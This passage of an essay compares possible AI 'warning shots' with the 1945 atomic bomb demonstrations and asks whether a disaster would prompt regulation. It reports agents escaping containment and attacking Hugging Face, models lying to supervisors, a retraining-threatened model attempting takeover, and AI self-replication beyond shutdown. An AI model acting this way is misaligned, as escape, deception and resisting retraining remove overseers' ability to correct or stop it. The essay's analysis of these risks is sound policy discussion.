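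Readers replied that governments had done better elsewhere. Without waiting for a catastrophe, they had dealt with the Y2K computer bug, set up a system to track asteroids, and helped secure Soviet weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. The pandemic was also an unclear lesson about laboratories because its origin was disputed. Still, Soares's example is a serious problem for anyone who expects a disaster to persuade people. One reader cited a prediction market that gave only a 7 per cent chance of a prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028, an estimate that looks too low after the summer of 2026.

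Small incidents are especially easy to dismiss. The writer Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", in a passage quoted under Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. An attempt that does little harm will usually look clumsy or even funny. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened its users, and people set its threats to music. Each time nothing terrible follows, engineers fix the immediate fault and people get a little more used to such incidents.

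*Preparing for a warning shot* argues against the older view that no partial failures would come before a catastrophe. Companies now replace their models often, so a model that expects to be retrained might make a desperate, badly planned attempt to take control. Models are also very good at some things and poor at others, and may overestimate their abilities. As two readers pointed out, the attack on Hugging Face supports the general expectation that partial failures will come first. The paper's main advice is to decide in advance how to respond to a warning shot, before panic or commercial interest distorts people's judgement.

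### Comparing a bomb test with an AI test

| Question | Bomb test | Staged AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the display prove the danger? | Mostly | Sometimes, but often only by inference |
| Is it safe to hold? | Yes, apart from fallout | Only if the containment works |
| Can witnesses check it? | Yes, even from abroad | Only with access to the model |
| Do they trust the demonstrator? | Allies more than rivals | Often not |
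| Is a limit ready to adopt? | Detailed but flawed plans by 1946 | Company rules, little between governments |

Witnesses don't need a theory to see that a nuclear explosion destroys things, though they can still misjudge it, as Alexandrov did when he shrugged at Bikini. Some AI tests are almost as direct. When OpenAI's agents broke out through unknown flaws in its systems, engineers could examine the flaws and repair them. But a model that lies to its supervisors in a test has shown only a tendency. To conclude that this could lead to catastrophe, an official has to believe that the model would do the same outside the test, that more capable successors would too, that they could succeed, and that nobody would stop them. Two officials who watch the same test can therefore reach very different estimates. One who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives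 at 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, while one who gives each step 50 per cent arrives at about 6 per cent. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly describe the risk of AI accidents as subtle, dependent on theory or apparently fantastic.

Distance usually protects the spectators at a bomb test, and the explosion destroys the bomb. An AI model still exists after its test, and a thief could copy it. Its developers also have to contain the ability they want to demonstrate, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026. They can make the test safer by cutting the model off from the internet and giving it imitation targets, but this makes the result easier for sceptics to dismiss. Planners in 1945 faced much the same trade-off between safety and persuasion.

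Verification is harder for AI in one way and easier in another. A government can detect a foreign nuclear test without permission, but an AI test leaves nothing to observe from abroad. METR could investigate the July attack only because OpenAI let it in. Yet anyone with access to a model can repeat a test hundreds of times under different conditions, while America had only about ten bombs in 1946. Granting access may, however, reveal commercial or military secrets. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the same problem in the 1940s, finding it hard to imagine inspections that would have given America enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

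People don't always trust those who are right. The Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb, but General Groves had usually told people it would need twenty, and the public believed him because he was the person most likely to know the secrets. The scientists were more accurate in their warnings, but the diplomat George Kennan thought they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens", and Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist".

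AI companies' warnings may also be doubted because the companies can profit from seeming to own something powerful. *Preparing for a warning shot* mentions the accusation that leading laboratories have exaggerated signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended. Researchers who believe the risks are very high may, consciously or not, overstate ambiguous evidence to encourage caution. A company's claims are more believable when it gives up revenue because of them, or when a competitor or an outside laboratory gets the same result. In the summer of 1945, only the American government could have demonstrated the bomb, so nobody else could have confirmed its claims by repeating the demonstration.

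Even a trusted demonstration must be followed by a sensible rule. The American plan of 1946 relied partly on diluting isotopes to make them useless for bombs, much as the Franck committee had suggested. Dilution turned out not to work, so quick agreement at the United Nations might have given governments a false sense of safety.

Dario Amodei said that he would support much stronger regulation given better evidence of imminent danger and enough detail to write effective rules. The Hugging Face attack provided plenty of detail for rules on confining and monitoring agents, but very little for rules on how capable a model should be allowed to become. Controlling computer chips may be one practical way to limit capability. Yudkowsky, quoted in the replies to Soares, sees some merit in controlling them as governments controlled uranium, since few companies can make them, but he warns that better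 software could keep reducing the number of chips needed. He adds that AI, unlike bombs, produces growing wealth until it reaches some unknown level at which it destroys the world.

Critics can also call a staged AI test artificial, because the researchers wrote the scenario and may have steered the model into misbehaving. An explosion on an island would have been artificial too, but everyone would have known that the bomb would work the same way over a city. Nobody can yet say that a model will behave the same way outside a test. The best reply is to publish the whole scenario, let critics change it, and compare the results with unplanned incidents. A display may also spur rivals. The use of the bomb led the Soviet Union to speed up its bomb project and Britain to restart its own, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation of an official American account of how the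 bomb was made. But AI companies and governments are already racing, so a test that reveals a danger without explaining how to reproduce it may add little. This argument is weaker when the test reveals an ability that rivals did not know was possible.

### Whether AI needs its own Hiroshima

Some people in the field expect governments not to act until an AI system kills many people. NDTV reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, said at a summit in New Delhi that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would jolt world leaders into acting. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he describes hearing this from the head of an AI company, who called such an event "the best we can hope for". The executive reasoned that governments would not regulate AI without such a disaster,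 and that without regulation there would be a much bigger one.

That reasoning combines a prediction that governments will act only after deaths with a judgement that the deaths would be worth it. One can accept the prediction and reject the judgement. Russell evidently doesn't excuse governments for waiting, since Fortune (2026) reports that he told AFP it was "a total dereliction of duty" to let companies play Russian roulette with everyone's lives. Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, writes that she will never hope for a disaster, because she is trying to prevent disasters.

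The claim is too strong as a prediction. Governments banned blinding lasers when the lasers had hurt almost nobody, and OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of test results. It is more plausible that no government will impose binding limits that sacrifice a technology's profit and military advantage until people have died. Nothing that governments did in the months after the Hugging Face breach contradicts this narrower prediction. But deaths might not be enough. Governments kept bombing cities after the bombing had killed thousands, and Soares saw little change after a pandemic that killed millions.

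Hiroshima is also a poor model for the restraint AI would need. A government can own a nuclear weapon for eighty years without firing it, but companies build AI models to use them, and some of the danger arises during training and testing, before release. The most important restraint for AI would be closer to a limit on arsenals or to international control, neither of which followed from the deaths of 1945.

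For an AI disaster to produce restraint, people would also have to understand what had happened. Elmore imagines an AI system that runs machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it has concluded that this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have lost interest or made up their minds. In Hiroshima the destruction was obvious immediately, and Truman announced within a day that an atomic bomb had caused it. Elmore concludes that an accident will persuade only people who already have some idea of what it means, so campaigners have to do the same explaining beforehand whether or not a disaster comes. Another reader thinks accidents are useful mainly to engineers, who can study them as investigators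 study air crashes, which requires good records more than deaths.

People who judge that deaths would be worth it usually rely on simple arithmetic. Suppose a disaster kills 10,000 people but makes a later catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion of us slightly less likely. On a crude count of lives, the disaster is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than 10,000 divided by 8 billion, or about 1.25 in a million. Almost any disaster could pass this test, which is a good reason to distrust it. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the disaster itself gets out of control and kills everyone. If that chance is greater than the reduction in later risk, the disaster makes things worse even by this count, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either number. The calculation also omits the objection that the 10,000 never agreed to die so that others could learn.

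A first AI disaster might not stay small. The bombs of 1945 were weak compared with those that followed, and America had only two of them. An AI system could act in many places at once and adapt to attempts to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to shut it down. They think any disaster that people survive will almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and so may not convince anyone that a more intelligent one would be dangerous.

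They may be wrong about how competent such a system would be, and the uneven abilities of current models make failed attempts more likely than they once seemed. But a series of failed attempts doesn't guarantee that the first successful one will be limited. In August 1945 Truman could stop the atomic bombing with an order, because people had to assemble each bomb and load it onto an aircraft. If an AI system had already copied itself onto computers in many countries, perhaps nobody could give such an order.
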